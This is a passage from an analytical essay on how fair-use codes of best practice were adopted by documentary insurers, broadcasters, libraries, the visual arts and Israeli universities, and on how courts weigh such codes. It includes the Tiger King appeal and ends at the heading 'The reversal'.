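That is near the bottom of MediaPro's range. Most of the cost of insuring a strong fair-use claim is the legal expense of winning the case.

AIG, Chubb and OneBeacon had no such help and asked only for a letter. On the same assumptions, a $1,000 surcharge would cover their expected loss only if the chance of a suit were about 0.3% or less. They must have believed that copyright owners rarely sue over a film that a competent lawyer has approved, and Jaszi's count of nine cases in about a decade gave them some reason to.

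The filmmaker keeps some of the risk. Beer, Levy and Rosini (2017) explain that a policy pays legal fees, damages and any settlement the insurer approves, but only within its limits and after the filmmaker has paid the deductible. The filmmaker also pays for the opinion letter. Doc Society's *Your Safer Film Guide* warns that mistakes in the long application can lead an insurer to refuse a claim.

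An insurance policy also does not keep a film online. Copyright claims on video platforms can take months to resolve even when the use is clearly fair, according to the International Documentary Association. *Planet of the Humans* was back online after about two weeks only because the complaint had gone through the formal statutory procedure.

The basic terms now appear on application forms. UTCLE, the University of Texas's training programme for lawyers, hosts online an undated insurance application with a tick-box for documentaries that rely on fair use. An applicant who ticks it must attach a letter from a lawyer who has reviewed the final production. On this form, unlike the one Gibson described, a lawyer's opinion that the use is fair can get the clip covered.

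### What filmmakers reported in 2014

Nearly nine years after the release, Aufderheide and Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar at Rutgers University, surveyed 489 documentary filmmakers online. The Wyncote Foundation paid for the work. Aufderheide and Sinnreich, in *Documentarians, Fair Use, and Best Practices*, give these results:

- 60% had recently relied on fair use in a production.
- 99% reported no difficulty with insurers, and 95% none with broadcasters, provided they had a lawyer's letter.
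- 70% said they had at least a good understanding of fair use.
- 75% considered it "absolutely necessary" or "very useful" to documentary makers.

The figures for insurers and broadcasters are a striking change from the 2004 interviews, in which insurance was the main obstacle. But they cover only claims that a lawyer had already approved. They leave out directors whose lawyers refused to sign, who couldn't afford a lawyer, or who cut the clip to be safe. If the 99% refers to the filmmakers who had recently relied on fair use, it describes about 293 people, three of whom had trouble.

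The same survey suggests that many clips never reached an insurer. Many respondents had asked or paid for permission when they believed they didn't need it, and most had changed a film because of copyright concerns, though often for reasons unrelated to fair use. The journal version, *Documentarians, fair use, and free expression* (Aufderheide and Sinnreich, 2015), reports that the filmmakers made these decisions themselves, not a gatekeeper. They were worried about the risk and often didn't know that insurers had dropped their old rule requiring clearance and, like broadcasters, now accepted fair use.

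Aufderheide had helped to create the statement, and the survey report recommended promoting it further, which is a reason for caution about words like "transformed". There is less reason to doubt answers about whether an insurer turned down a claim, because a filmmaker can report that as a plain fact. The larger problem is that an online survey about fair use is likely to attract people who already care about it, which would inflate the 60% more than the 99%.

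The survey also had no comparison group, because nobody put the same questions to a similar sample in 2004 or to makers of fiction films. It is good evidence that insurers routinely covered fair use claims that a lawyer had approved by 2014, especially since the insurers had announced this themselves, but it cannot show that the statement caused them to.

Records of what filmmakers did are a useful supplement to surveys. At a 2016 conference, Aufderheide described how much fair-use work Donaldson's law firm had done for films at Sundance, according to notes Tushnet published. The firm had handled no such films in 2005, five in 2010, with 730 fair-use questions between them, and more than 25 by 2015. Some of that growth may reflect the firm's reputation, since a filmmaker who needed a letter would naturally go to Donaldson. Still, filmmakers were paying for these reviews, and the growth is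 too large to be explained by who answers surveys.

Aufderheide's 2024 retrospective has no newer figures, but practitioners still describe a similar arrangement. Stephanie Jenkins, who finds and licenses archive footage for Ken Burns's documentaries, said in the Society of American Archivists' *Archives in Context Season 9 Episode 6* (2026) that Netflix, HBO and PBS each accept different amounts of fair use. Rachel Antell, who does similar work in California, said that copyright lawyers review a film a couple of times during production. So insurers and broadcasters have accepted the principle, but the lawyers still argue over individual clips.

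### Did the statement do it?

The statement was part of a wider campaign. Two months before its release, academics, filmmakers, litigators and people from law-school clinics met in Washington to discuss how to make copyright law more usable. Lewis's *Rapporteur's Report* lists written best practices as one of several approaches, along with research into abuses of copyright and simpler licensing. In September 2006 American University's law school brought clinics together again to build a network of legal help for filmmakers. The campaign also received plenty of publicity, including screenings at the annual meeting of the Copyright Society, whose members are copyright lawyers. Perhaps the free legal help and publicity changed the insurers' minds, and the statement mainly gave the campaign a name.

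Stanford's offer of free defence cannot explain the decisions of the first broadcasters and the first insurer. IFC and PBS had accepted unlicensed clips by the spring of 2006, before the clinics met that September and almost a year before Stanford's offer. AIG insured Hurt's film without Stanford's help.

The promise of free or cheap lawyers may well explain the MediaPro deal, however. *Fair Use Has a Posse*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called that promise "the key" to the deal. MediaPro's public announcement did more to start the competition among insurers than AIG's quiet policy.

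Fiction films provide a rough comparison. Fair use also applies to them, and they need the same kind of insurance. Fiction filmmakers could read the same court decisions and press coverage, but they had no statement of their own, and licensing stayed normal. Speaking at the same conference as Aufderheide, Donaldson said that the major studios still cleared everything, down to the spines of books on a shelf. The only studio film Donaldson had seen rely on fair use was a biography of Steve Jobs, and even that one cut an advertisement down substantially. The fair use question on the insurance application is likewise for documentaries only.

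So better court decisions and a general change of mood among insurers were not enough. But studios differ from documentary makers in other ways. They can afford to clear the rights to everything on a bookshelf in shot, and they sell licences themselves, so they have little reason to discourage the practice of buying them. A song in a romantic comedy is also harder to defend as fair use than a song in a film about misogyny in rap. The free legal defence and most of the publicity were also aimed at documentaries, so comparing them with studio films can't separate the effect of the statement from the effect of that help.

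Independent fiction is more informative, because its makers are as poor as documentary makers. Donaldson said they don't have the staff or money to clear everything. When they made dramas based on real events, such as *Lovelace*, about the star of *Deep Throat*, the firm called the films "hybrids" and applied the reasoning of the documentary code. Nobody had written a code for these films, but their makers needed fair use and had a lawyer who knew how to apply the documentary makers' text. This suggests that the reasoning in the statement was useful well outside the group that wrote it, but also that people adopted it where licensing was impossible or too expensive.

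A code had much less effect without a campaign. Communication scholars published one in 2010, but the associations that had adopted it showed little interest in promoting it. Five years later, only a third of scholars in the field knew it existed. Aufderheide concluded at the 2016 conference that the codes "do nothing" until a community takes them up.

The evidence best fits an account in which the statement and a few well-placed people played different roles. Lawyers and insurers could already make an exception for one film, as Riffe's case shows. The statement made the exception repeatable, because every lawyer, broadcaster and underwriter could check a film against the same text. But a few well-placed people had to get them to try it, and at least one company advertised the result only after Stanford's offer persuaded it to. Without the statement, each new film would probably have needed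 someone like Donaldson to secure an exception.

### The same trade writes guidance on generative AI

In spring 2023 Antell and Jennifer Petrucelli were looking for photographs of a woman from the early 1900s for a historical documentary. After a thorough search, they were confident that none existed. Then a photograph of her appeared in a cut of the film. The production team explained that they had generated it with AI and hadn't decided whether to tell the audience. In response, Antell, Petrucelli and Jenkins founded the Archival Producers Alliance for people who find, check and license historical material for films.

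The Archival Producers Alliance followed part of the 2005 method when it wrote *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024). Aufderheide explained the method to the Alliance's members and later became its senior adviser. A committee of 17 met weekly from January to March 2024, and about 230 members could comment on the draft. The document covers newly generated material and alterations that could mislead viewers, but not minor retouching and restoration.

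It has four parts.

Filmmakers should consider keeping historical material in its original form, or tell the audience when they haven't. Animating a photograph, for instance, could imply that someone filmed the scene.

The production team should put a temporary watermark on synthetic material and keep a cue sheet that records, for each item, the prompts, the software version, the date, any reference material with its copyright status, and where the item appears in the film. The audience should also be able to tell what is synthetic, through a caption, a distinctive frame or the narration. A notice at the start isn't enough on its own, because people often see films in excerpts.

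Producers should work with lawyers who follow the field, and check whether their use of AI creates risks that their insurance policy excludes.

**Simulated people.** Before recreating someone's face or voice, filmmakers should make a reasonable search for real recordings and get consent where appropriate.

The Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025), which passes the guidance on to producers, gives an example of the last part. The director Haley Watson wanted a subject named Jaime to read from old diaries, but Jaime had since transitioned and their voice had changed. Watson used an AI voice generator to recreate the earlier voice, and Jaime took part throughout.

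The Archival Producers Alliance involved insurers and broadcasters in its AI guidelines at a much earlier stage than the filmmakers had with their 2005 statement. Two employees of the insurer QBE North America, two standards executives from PBS and a partner in Donaldson's firm commented on the draft. People from PBS and ITVS sit on the advisory board. In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the Alliance's directors wrote that it wanted funders to add its principles to their application forms and broadcasters to add them to their delivery requirements.

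Funders have gone furthest in adopting the guidance. The Sundance Institute and the International Documentary Association run a common application for filmmakers seeking money from many foundations. They asked the Alliance to help write an AI section for the application's third version, which now refers applicants to the guidance. About 100 filmmakers and organisations, including festivals and production companies, have endorsed the guidance.

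PBS published the directors' article on its standards website. In it, they describe the guidance as closely aligned with PBS's own rules. But PBS had already sent producers its own memo on generative AI, and publishing an article is a much weaker step than requiring compliance. In the 2026 interview, Antell and Jenkins named no broadcaster or insurer that requires filmmakers to follow the guidance, and Jenkins said the Alliance had no means of policing it.

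One obstacle is that the guidance gives insurers less to act on than the 2005 statement did. Insurers pay for lawsuits, and misleading an audience about a photograph, though serious for a documentary maker, doesn't necessarily lead to one. Cue sheets could help an underwriter as MediaPro's shot list did, by showing where every item came from. But the filmmakers of 2005 took a position on which uses were lawful, so a lawyer could sign a letter saying that a film kept within it. The Alliance considered the law on AI too unsettled to take such a position, so its guidance lists questions for a lawyer to look into.

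## Adoption by libraries, schools, museums and software archives

At a university library, a librarian decides whether to put old photographs online, sometimes with a dean or the university's lawyers. The library does not have to buy insurance first, and the university pays if the decision is wrong. A university ought to be easier to persuade than a film's insurer because it benefits from the uses it allows. But it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a university has been persuaded, because few advertise which uses they no longer ask permission for.

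Librarians were often the main obstacle to fair use in their own libraries. Aufderheide (2016), in *Leveraging exceptions and limitations for digital curation and online collections*, reports that colleagues and university lawyers would often have cooperated with them. Some librarians let a reading go online under fair use only every third year. Others told scholars to travel, at great cost, to see documents that the library could have scanned.

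A librarian who wants to go ahead may still need a superior's approval. Aufderheide, Butler and Jaszi (2014), in *Power to the People*, argue that a code helps the librarian show a dean that the project is normal in the profession and that experts have checked the reasoning. The research libraries' code recommends managing risk, which means reducing it to an acceptable level instead of waiting for it to disappear. In the same passage, the Association of Research Libraries claims that librarians had already lowered the risk "simply by articulating their consensus". One clause of the copyright statute makes this partly true, even though librarians can't change the law by agreeing with each other.

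### Relief for reasonable mistakes

Section 504(c)(2) of the Copyright Act requires a court to cancel statutory damages against nonprofit educational institutions, libraries and archives if they believed, on reasonable grounds, that their use was fair (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*). The rule also covers their employees when they act within the scope of their jobs.

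The clause matters only after a court has rejected the institution's fair use defense. A code that the profession wrote and lawyers reviewed is good evidence that the institution's mistake was reasonable, even if the judge disagrees with the code. Congress also intended the copyright owner to bear the burden of proof on the user's good faith, according to the House report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*.

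This relief would be worth little for a single clip, because most of the expected cost is the legal defence. But statutory damages grow with the number of works, much faster than legal fees do. Suppose a library posts 10,000 photographs belonging to one agency, each a separate work, and a court finds that none of this was fair use. At the minimum of $750 each, the library would owe $7.5 million. With the relief, it would owe the agency's actual losses and any profits the library made, which might be close to nothing if nobody had been selling licences for the pictures. The agency would also have less reason to sue.

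Even with this relief, a court can still order the library to take the photographs down and pay the agency's legal fees. The clause applies to infringement by copying, so it is less certain to help a library that shows a film to an audience. Public broadcasters get a narrower version of the relief. The clause does not list artists, commercial publishers or museums, although a museum's library or archive might qualify.

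State universities have a further protection. The statute still makes states liable for infringement, but the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly removed their immunity from damages.

Staff can rely on the clause only if they know about it. Some libraries explain it in their guidance, such as UMass Medical School's *Section § 504(c)(2)*.

### What research libraries changed

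The 2012 library code suits a cautious institution better than the filmmakers' statement does. Both list limitations, but for each of its eight situations the library code also lists "enhancements", which are precautions beyond what the profession considers necessary. A university lawyer can therefore see which precautions are optional and choose how many to add.

The clearest change of policy came from the Consortium of College and University Media Centers, whose members run campus audiovisual services. It had earlier accepted restrictive guidelines that copyright owners promoted. According to Aufderheide, because the consortium's members controlled the equipment and recordings, many universities in practice could not rely on fair use for film and sound. After the library code came out, the consortium's board invited the code's coordinators to speak at its national convention, dropped the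 old guidelines and endorsed the code.

Several universities also began doing things they had avoided:

- **Berkeley** put a largely unlabelled collection of historic photographs online and made it easy to complain. Its library director said that the library had received only praise and information about the pictures.
- **Colorado-Boulder** decided that it could copy VHS cassettes to digital files when nobody sold a commercial version.
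- **Santa Barbara** hosted a task force that wrote standards for the whole University of California, allowing theses with unlicensed material into online repositories.
- **American University** let lecturers decide how long video clips stayed on a course site during the term.

These changes are real, but Aufderheide, one of the code's coordinators, chose the examples, and the last comes from her own university. She does not say how many of the association's members changed their policies, or how many were already doing these things. The Berkeley case is still useful evidence about risk. If a library invites complaints about a large collection and gets none, its lawyers have some reason to think that the next collection will not lead to a lawsuit.

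Vendors of independent films had also been pressuring librarians. They charged libraries a high price for each video, which they defended as a way of supporting filmmakers, and feared that libraries would invoke fair use to put films they had already bought on course websites. They urged librarians to "protect independent film" by not relying on fair use.

The Association of Research Libraries still promotes the code. Its *Celebrating 50+ Years of Fair Use* (2026) traces Fair Use Week, which reached its thirteenth year in 2026, to the code.

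### What is known about schools

Teachers' adoption of the 2008 media literacy code is much harder to assess. The Association of Research Libraries reported in 2012 that school systems in Wisconsin, Virginia and Maryland had put the code's language into their standards. It also reported that the National Writing Project, a network for writing teachers, had trained all its members to use the code.

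A district's standards can help a teacher in roughly the way an insurance endorsement helps a filmmaker, because the employer has agreed in advance to a kind of use. But the report does not give the number of districts or show that teachers changed their lessons. It comes from an organisation that was promoting its own code at the time, and it overstates at least one other item on the same list, which says that every insurer in the field offered filmmakers fair-use cover within a year at no extra cost. The main insurers took longer, and MediaPro planned a surcharge. The account of schools is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the sponsors' own statement.

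### Surveys before and after the visual arts code

The College Art Association, which represents artists, art historians and others in the visual arts, published its code in February 2015. It surveyed the field in 2013 and again from about September 2015 to January 2016, so its code is the only one of the four American codes here with measurements from before and after publication.

Aufderheide, Sinnreich and Imperiale (2016), in *Visual Arts in Digital and Online Environments*, analysed 2,394 replies to the second survey. Of the respondents, 63% knew the code and 64% had relied on fair use at some point. Among those who had relied on it, 11% had first done so after the code appeared, which is about 170 people, or 7% of the sample.

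The figures on employers are more impressive. Among respondents who worked for institutions, 43% said their employer had updated its fair-use policy in the previous five years, and 57% of those said the update came after the code. If the updates had been spread evenly over the five years, less than a fifth would have come after the code. The true share was probably lower than 57%, because people remember recent changes better and several respondents may have worked for the same museum. But respondents would have to have forgotten many earlier updates for memory to explain the whole difference.

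Yale University Press based new guidelines for scholarly art books on the code. The College Art Association stopped requiring permission for every image in its three major publications. The Menil Collection and the Museum of Fine Arts, both in Houston, changed their policies on press use after consulting the code, and the Museum of Fine Arts also used it to decide how large its online images could be.

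Rebekah Modrak, an artist at the University of Michigan, made a website and video mocking Best Made Co., a company with a Brooklyn-hipster image, and received a letter demanding that she stop. The College Art Association referred her to the university's lawyers, who supported her. When she wrote about the affair for a Routledge journal, the editors wanted Best Made's permission for the pictures, but she used the code to persuade them that they didn't need it. Routledge is a commercial publisher and could not have counted on the protection of § 504(c)(2), so the code can sometimes work without it.

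Individual habits changed much less. Aufderheide reports in *A Fair Use Code Changes Practice in the Visual Arts* that the great majority still asked for permission first, much as they had in 2013. About a third still reported abandoning or avoiding projects, or delays of more than three months. Only half of those who had heard of the code had used it.

The two surveys also reached different groups. The association sent the first to 35,000 past and present members, according to Copyright Evidence's *Aufderheide, Milosevic and Bello (2015)*, a summary in a database of copyright research. The second went to more than 26,000 members, about 9% of whom answered, according to Copyright Evidence's *Aufderheide, Sinnreich, Imperiale, and Silvernail (2016)*. People who cared about fair use were presumably more likely to reply, which would make awareness and use of the code look higher than they were.

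Another survey about a year later found little change. Newman and Aufderheide report in *Visual Arts Community Shifts Practice on Fair Use* that respondents were 2% less likely to avoid or abandon projects and 4% less likely to suffer delays. With almost 1,000 replies, differences that small could be due to chance even if the samples had been random. More than a third of respondents still hadn't heard of the code, about the same share as before. Half said they had avoided or abandoned projects since the code came out.

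Respondents described further changes at institutions they did not name, including a college that restored art history courses it had cancelled for fear of infringement. This fits the earlier survey, in which editors reported more change than any other occupation. When an editor stops demanding permissions, everyone who writes for the publication benefits, even those who have never read the code.

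Artists may have needed the College Art Association's code least. Even before 2015, they were the one group in the field that did not generally expect to ask permission. For *You Be The Judge*, Lehrburger (2016) interviewed artists about a hypothetical installation that used news websites and broadcasts, and concluded that visual artists did not need a code. Lehrburger argued that the association had mixed descriptions of existing practice with hopes for what practice would become, and that it could tell artists what their peers accepted but not what a court would accept. This criticism matters less for editors, whose main difficulty was an internal rule they could change.

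### Old software and digital locks

A software archive has to copy a program to preserve it. For example, to open an architect's drawings from 1993, it may need to copy the original design program from a floppy disk and run it in an emulator, which imitates an old computer on a new one. The 2018 code for software preservation addresses whether such copying is fair use.

There is much less evidence about what archives did with this code. A legal background paper by the Center for Media & Social Impact defends the code by citing Sag and other scholars who find fair use predictable, but it gives no data on which archives adopted the code or what they preserved as a result.

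The code also doesn't solve the problem of digital locks. The old design program might not start without a hardware key that the architect lost years ago. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act bans breaking such locks, separately from the ban on infringement, so an archive may break the law by getting around the lock even if the copying is fair.

Congress provided a way to obtain exemptions, which works in a three-year cycle:

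1. People who want an exemption petition the Copyright Office, describing a class of works and what they want to do with them.
2. Supporters and opponents submit written evidence, and the Office holds hearings.
3. The supporters have to show that the use is probably lawful and that the lock is hindering it, or is likely to in the next three years. The Office also considers effects on preservation, teaching and criticism, and on the market for the works.
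4. The head of the Office consults the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides.

An exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it. It lets people bypass the digital lock on a work, but what they do with the work afterwards must still be lawful.

Supporters of an exemption must first show that the use is probably lawful, and a fair-use code is relevant to that. It does not help them show that a digital lock hinders the use. In 2010, nearly five years after their fair-use statement appeared, documentary makers won an exemption for using short portions of films on DVD for criticism or comment. How much the statement contributed is uncertain. The exemption does not mention it or adopt its four situations, and the same rule gave college teachers and makers of noncommercial videos the same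 permission.

The Librarian of Congress first granted a general exemption for preserving computer programs in October 2018. The finished code of best practices could not have played a large part in that decision, which relied on evidence that libraries and archives had submitted before the code was published. The exemption covered only programs no longer reasonably available on the market, and an archive could not let people use them outside its premises.

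When the consortium of university media centres adopted the library code, it encouraged members to break the encryption on DVDs for fair uses. The code could support the use of clips from the DVDs, but breaking the encryption was lawful only under an exemption.

### A code for Israeli universities

Israel replaced its older, narrower exceptions with an American-style fair-use provision in its Copyright Act of 2007. Universities then had a vague standard and no leading case on teaching. According to the University of Haifa's *Access to Knowledge in Higher Education*, law clinics at the university and the College of Management began bringing higher education institutions together in 2009 to agree on what the provision allowed. Law professors Niva Elkin-Koren and Orit Fischman-Afori led the work.

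The Accessible Education Forum's *Code of Best Practice* sets numerical limits, unlike the American codes. A lecturer may put one-fifth of a book or a whole article on a course website, but must need it for the course and sign a declaration saying so. The library must have lawful access to a copy of the book, there must be no lawful free version online, and only enrolled students and staff may see the scan.

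A lecturer who wants to use 60 pages of a 250-page history book would exceed the quick rule of one-fifth, or 50 pages. The use may still be fair, because the forum calls one-fifth a minimum and a rule of thumb. If the general principles leave the lecturer unsure, a body the university has appointed for this purpose decides. The code thus gives each university its own reviewer, of the kind filmmakers had to hire. It advises much more restraint with textbooks, which students would otherwise buy.

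Two publishers, Schocken and the Bialik Institute, sued the Hebrew University over course readings. On 27 November 2013 the Jerusalem District Court approved a settlement that let the university use up to 20% of a book, or a full article, without permission or a licence fee. Haifa describes the terms as basically reflecting the code. Haifa helped write the code, but the two texts support its description, because both allow the same fraction of a book and restrict use to enrolled students.

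The universities and the publishers interpreted the settlement very differently. The university paid 300,000 shekels, about $85,000, without admitting liability. Law.co.il's *Unprecedented settlement in Israel clearly delineates fair digital use* (2013) explains that the agreement excluded e-books, would expire at the end of 2017 unless the parties extended it, and set no precedent. The site still expected publishers who had once called 20% fair to have trouble denying it in court later. Racheli Edelman, Schocken's publisher, rejected that reading in a comment on Duke University Libraries' *Fair use, Georgia State, and the rest of the world* (2013). She wrote that the publishers had accepted the term "fair use" only for the sake of the compromise and would never again agree to copying without payment.

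Edelman's account is closer to the terms of the agreement. The judge approved a contract and did not rule that 20% was fair. But the universities had settled on their own figure before they negotiated, and the publishers accepted it for four years. Without the code, the universities would have had to argue for a number that nobody was using yet.

Israeli libraries seem to have adopted the code widely. Academic libraries there base their copyright rules on it, according to the University of Haifa's *Copyright & Fair Use*, and are instructed to follow it in a code of practice for interlibrary loans. These working rules for staff are stronger evidence of adoption than a list of endorsements, though they do not show how much more material students received.

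Elkin-Koren and Fischman-Afori (2015), in *Taking Users' Rights to the Next Level*, propose that courts ask whether a user reasonably complied with a code, and limit liability if so, instead of concentrating on whether the use was in fact fair. Section 504(c)(2) already does part of this for American libraries and schools, because a reasonable belief that their use was fair protects them from statutory damages even when they are wrong. The proposal would extend similar protection to users the clause leaves out, but judges would first have to accept that a profession's own code is a good measure of what is reasonable.

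## What courts do with professional codes

The people behind the American codes thought judges already gave weight to a profession's own view of what is fair. Insurers and universities acted on the codes without waiting for a court to confirm this. A good test came in 2026, when a federal appeals court decided a case about the Netflix series *Tiger King*.

### Why judges might listen

In Madison's account, judges who face a close case look for a social practice they recognise, such as reviewing books, reporting news or teaching a class. A judge can easily see why a critic quoted three paragraphs of a novel, because everyone knows what reviewers do and roughly how much they quote. A code could explain documentary filmmaking to judges, few of whom know how a documentary gets made or why a director filming in someone's living room can't simply switch off the television.

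Madison's survey is evidence that judges favour familiar practices, but they may not let a profession set its own limits. A judge may agree that documentaries serve the public and still think that documentary makers use too much of other people's footage.

The codes had other supporters among lawyers. A reading list from the Association of Research Libraries (2019) includes an article by Jennifer Urban and Anthony Falzone, whose Stanford project had offered filmmakers a free defence, and a *Harvard Law Review* note that praised best practices as moderate and practical. The list also includes a 2011 article by the legal scholar Neal Netanel, which gives the codes less support. Netanel found that courts increasingly treat whether a use is transformative as decisive. A judge can often decide that by comparing the purposes of the two works, without hearing what a profession thinks is fair.

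### Custom had mostly helped copyright owners

Rothman's 2007 study of custom, the established practice of a trade, found that courts considered what an industry usually does, but that this mostly narrowed fair use. Copyright owners could prove that people paid for licences, and judges took the payments as a sign that the law required them. The copy-shop case that fits Gibson's cycle is one example. The Supreme Court gave owners a reason to offer such evidence when it held in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) that it matters whether a user profits "without paying the customary price".

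In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), a set dresser had bought a poster of a story quilt by the artist Faith Ringgold and hung it on a sitcom set. The poster was on screen for less than 30 seconds in all, and nobody in the show referred to it. The trial judge found fair use, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed. In *Why Custom Cannot Save Copyright's Fair Use Defense*, Rothman (2008) attributes the reversal mainly to the industry's custom of licensing artwork that appears in the background.

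The same court had ruled against the oil company Texaco in 1994 for photocopying journal articles for its scientists, partly because companies customarily bought licences for such copies. Rothman tends to agree that a company shouldn't make numerous copies instead of buying more subscriptions, but she objects to the court's reasoning, because companies had bought the licences to avoid being sued and had never meant to concede what the law required.

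Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago and a defender of custom in other fields, accepted much of this in his reply, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* (2008). He argued that a custom deserves respect only if it grew out of repeated voluntary dealings between the groups concerned, and that it should never bind strangers who systematically lose by it. He therefore rejected any licensing habit that owners had created by threatening to sue.

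But Epstein saw no such bullying in Ringgold's case. A producer who doesn't want to pay can hang a different picture, so the fee should be trivial. Routine licensing also avoids arguments about whether 30 seconds is too long, or whether it matters if a character mentions the poster.

Rothman answered that Ringgold and the makers of the sitcom were strangers in any useful sense, because they had no continuing business with each other and Ringgold's main work was not selling art to television. Nearly everyone owns some copyrights and uses other people's, so if taking part in that market were enough to stop two parties from being strangers, almost no one would count as strangers.

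For documentaries, at least, Rothman's argument is stronger than Epstein's. Epstein's solution works only if the producer can replace the picture. One of Rothman's examples is a documentary whose subject has a bedroom full of Elvis Presley posters. The director can't take them down without falsifying the scene, and the Presley estate will never need anything from the director in return.

### Six tests for the filmmakers' statement

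Rothman wants courts to consider six things before giving weight to a custom: how certain the custom is, what motivated it, whether it represents the people it affects, against whom a party is using it, what proposition it is meant to support, and what would follow if courts adopted it. Rothman's cases mostly concerned licensing habits, but the tests apply equally well to a code that favours users.

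A custom is certain if people in a trade agree on what it requires and follow it. The 2005 statement would have failed this test when it appeared, since documentary makers normally cleared everything and those who relied on fair use kept quiet. It would do better now. According to the International Documentary Association's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), all major streaming platforms show films that rely on fair use, and insurers routinely cover them. That is an advocate's claim, but it fits what insurers announced and filmmakers reported. However, the statement helped create this practice, so the practice is not independent evidence that the statement was right.

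Rothman gives more weight to a custom that expresses an ideal of fair conduct than to one that people follow to avoid litigation. The filmmakers' four principles meet this standard because the filmmakers asked what was fair, whatever an insurer might say. Some of the limitations, such as the warning about cutting to the beat of captured music, look more like caution. Courts should therefore hesitate to hold filmmakers to those limitations, for the same reason they should hesitate to treat a licence bought out of fear as an admission that one was needed.

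The statement does worst on representativeness. Rothman looks for owners as well as users, and small players as well as large ones. Documentary makers own footage themselves, but no record company or studio helped write the statement.

How much this matters depends on who is suing whom. If one documentary maker sues another for quoting an interview, both belong to the profession that wrote the statement, and a court could fairly hold them to it. A record company is outside that profession. Epstein did not discuss the filmmakers, but under his rule, too, their statement could not bind a company that loses licence fees and had no say in writing it.

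A copyright owner might also cite the statement against a filmmaker who ignored one of its limitations, because the filmmaker's own profession accepted that limit. But Rothman argues that even people who agreed to a guideline should not be bound by it if they understood it as a minimum, and the filmmakers wrote that their four situations do not exhaust fair use.

The statement can also support factual points more easily than it can support a claim that a particular use is fair. The judge has to decide whether the use is fair, and one side's opinion can't settle that. But the statement can help show, for example, that crews regularly film in rooms where a television is on, or that a director took the precautions colleagues expect.

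The last test is what would happen if courts deferred to users' codes. Every group of users would have a reason to write itself a generous one. Epstein also worried that once people habitually copy for free, nobody will build a licensing market that might have served both owners and users. His example was the Copyright Clearance Center, through which publishers sell permission to copy articles cheaply and in bulk. The worry is reasonable for journal articles, which thousands of researchers want in the same form. It is much weaker for a programme that happens to be on television during an interview, because finding the owner and agreeing a price would often cost more than the few seconds are worth.

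A court that followed Rothman could use the statement to learn how filmmakers work, but not to decide whether a song's owner deserves payment.

Rothman observed in 2010 that no court had yet assessed a statement of this kind, and little seems to have changed since. The International Documentary Association listed 35 decisions in its 2024 brief but identified none that relied on the filmmakers' statement. Michael Donaldson, one of the lawyers on that brief, had reviewed the statement and written opinion letters under it for years, so he would very probably have known of any favourable court opinion and cited it.

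### Sixty-six seconds of a funeral

In March 2020, Netflix released *Tiger King*, a seven-part documentary series about Joe Exotic, who ran a private zoo in Oklahoma. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and five other states, describes the facts of the lawsuit in its final ruling, *Whyte Monkee Productions, LLC v. Netflix, Inc.* (2026).

Timothy Sepi, a former cameraman at the zoo, filmed the funeral of Exotic's husband, Travis Maldonado, by leaving a camera running on a tripod. The video, almost 24 minutes long, streamed live on YouTube and stayed there. The fifth episode of *Tiger King* uses about 66 seconds of it, alternating Exotic's eulogy with an interview with Maldonado's mother, who says Exotic was acting. The court calculated that the clip makes up 2.58% of the episode and 0.35% of the series. It is also about 4.6% of Sepi's video.

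Sepi and Whyte Monkee Productions sued over this video and seven others. The trial judge ruled in April 2022 that Sepi did not own the other seven, because he had made them as the zoo's employee, and that using the funeral video was fair on all four factors.

While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and his foundation later licensed one of them to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines, so the two pictures served substantially the same purpose. The Court ruled only on the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, and held that a new meaning or message was not enough to make that factor favor fair use.

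A commercial user whose purpose is close to the original's needs a further reason for copying. Someone who parodies a song has one, because listeners have to recognise the song to get the joke. A satirist who borrows the same song to mock politicians could have used a different song, and has to explain why this one was necessary.

The Tenth Circuit first applied *Warhol* to *Tiger King* on 27 March 2024, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Whyte Monkee Productions v. Netflix*, and ruled against Netflix on the funeral video. The judges reasoned that the use was not transformative because the series commented on Joe Exotic, not on Sepi's creative decisions or intended meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Whyte Monkee Productions LLC v. Netflix Inc* (2024) explains that the court also found too little evidence about market harm and sent the case back to the trial court.

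This reasoning threatened most of the filmmakers' statement. Of its four categories, only critique is about commenting on the borrowed work. The director of the nurses documentary could still have shown *Ward Nine* to criticize its close-ups. But it would have been much harder to defend using eight seconds of it as an example of what Americans expected of nurses, or including the rerun on the retired nurse's television. The International Documentary Association predicted that directors would add irrelevant remarks about a clip's style just to be allowed to use it.

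On 2 May 2024 several groups asked the court to reconsider, and two of their briefs used the statement. The documentary association and four other film organisations called it "a measure of how consistent the jurisprudence has been". *Brief of Amici Curiae Authors Alliance, Electronic Frontier Foundation, American Library Association* (2024) cited the statement as a record of practice across the industry, and argued that creators had relied on decades of court decisions to develop such practices.

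Neither brief asked the judges to follow the statement. The drafters had hoped that judges would learn from filmmakers what was fair, but their allies now argued that the filmmakers' practice had grown out of the judges' own rulings. This was probably the wiser argument, because a judge can see that a whole industry has relied on earlier cases without thinking filmmakers impartial. But it also means that the statement adds no new evidence about whether those cases were right.

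The Motion Picture Association (2024) also supported rehearing. Its members are Paramount, Sony, Universal, Disney, Warner Bros. and Netflix's studio, which did not help pay for the brief. These studios own many of the films that documentary makers quote, yet they argued that filmmakers may use short clips as historical reference points without commenting on them. The studios also make documentaries and films based on real events, so a narrow fair use rule would have hurt them.

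The studios did not mention the filmmakers' statement, and they insisted that courts judge each use on its facts. Their support is still relevant to Rothman's test of representativeness, because it shows that some large owners who took no part in the drafting accept part of what the filmmakers wrote. It is not evidence about record companies or commercial archives, which sell most of what they own and borrow little.

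### The reversal

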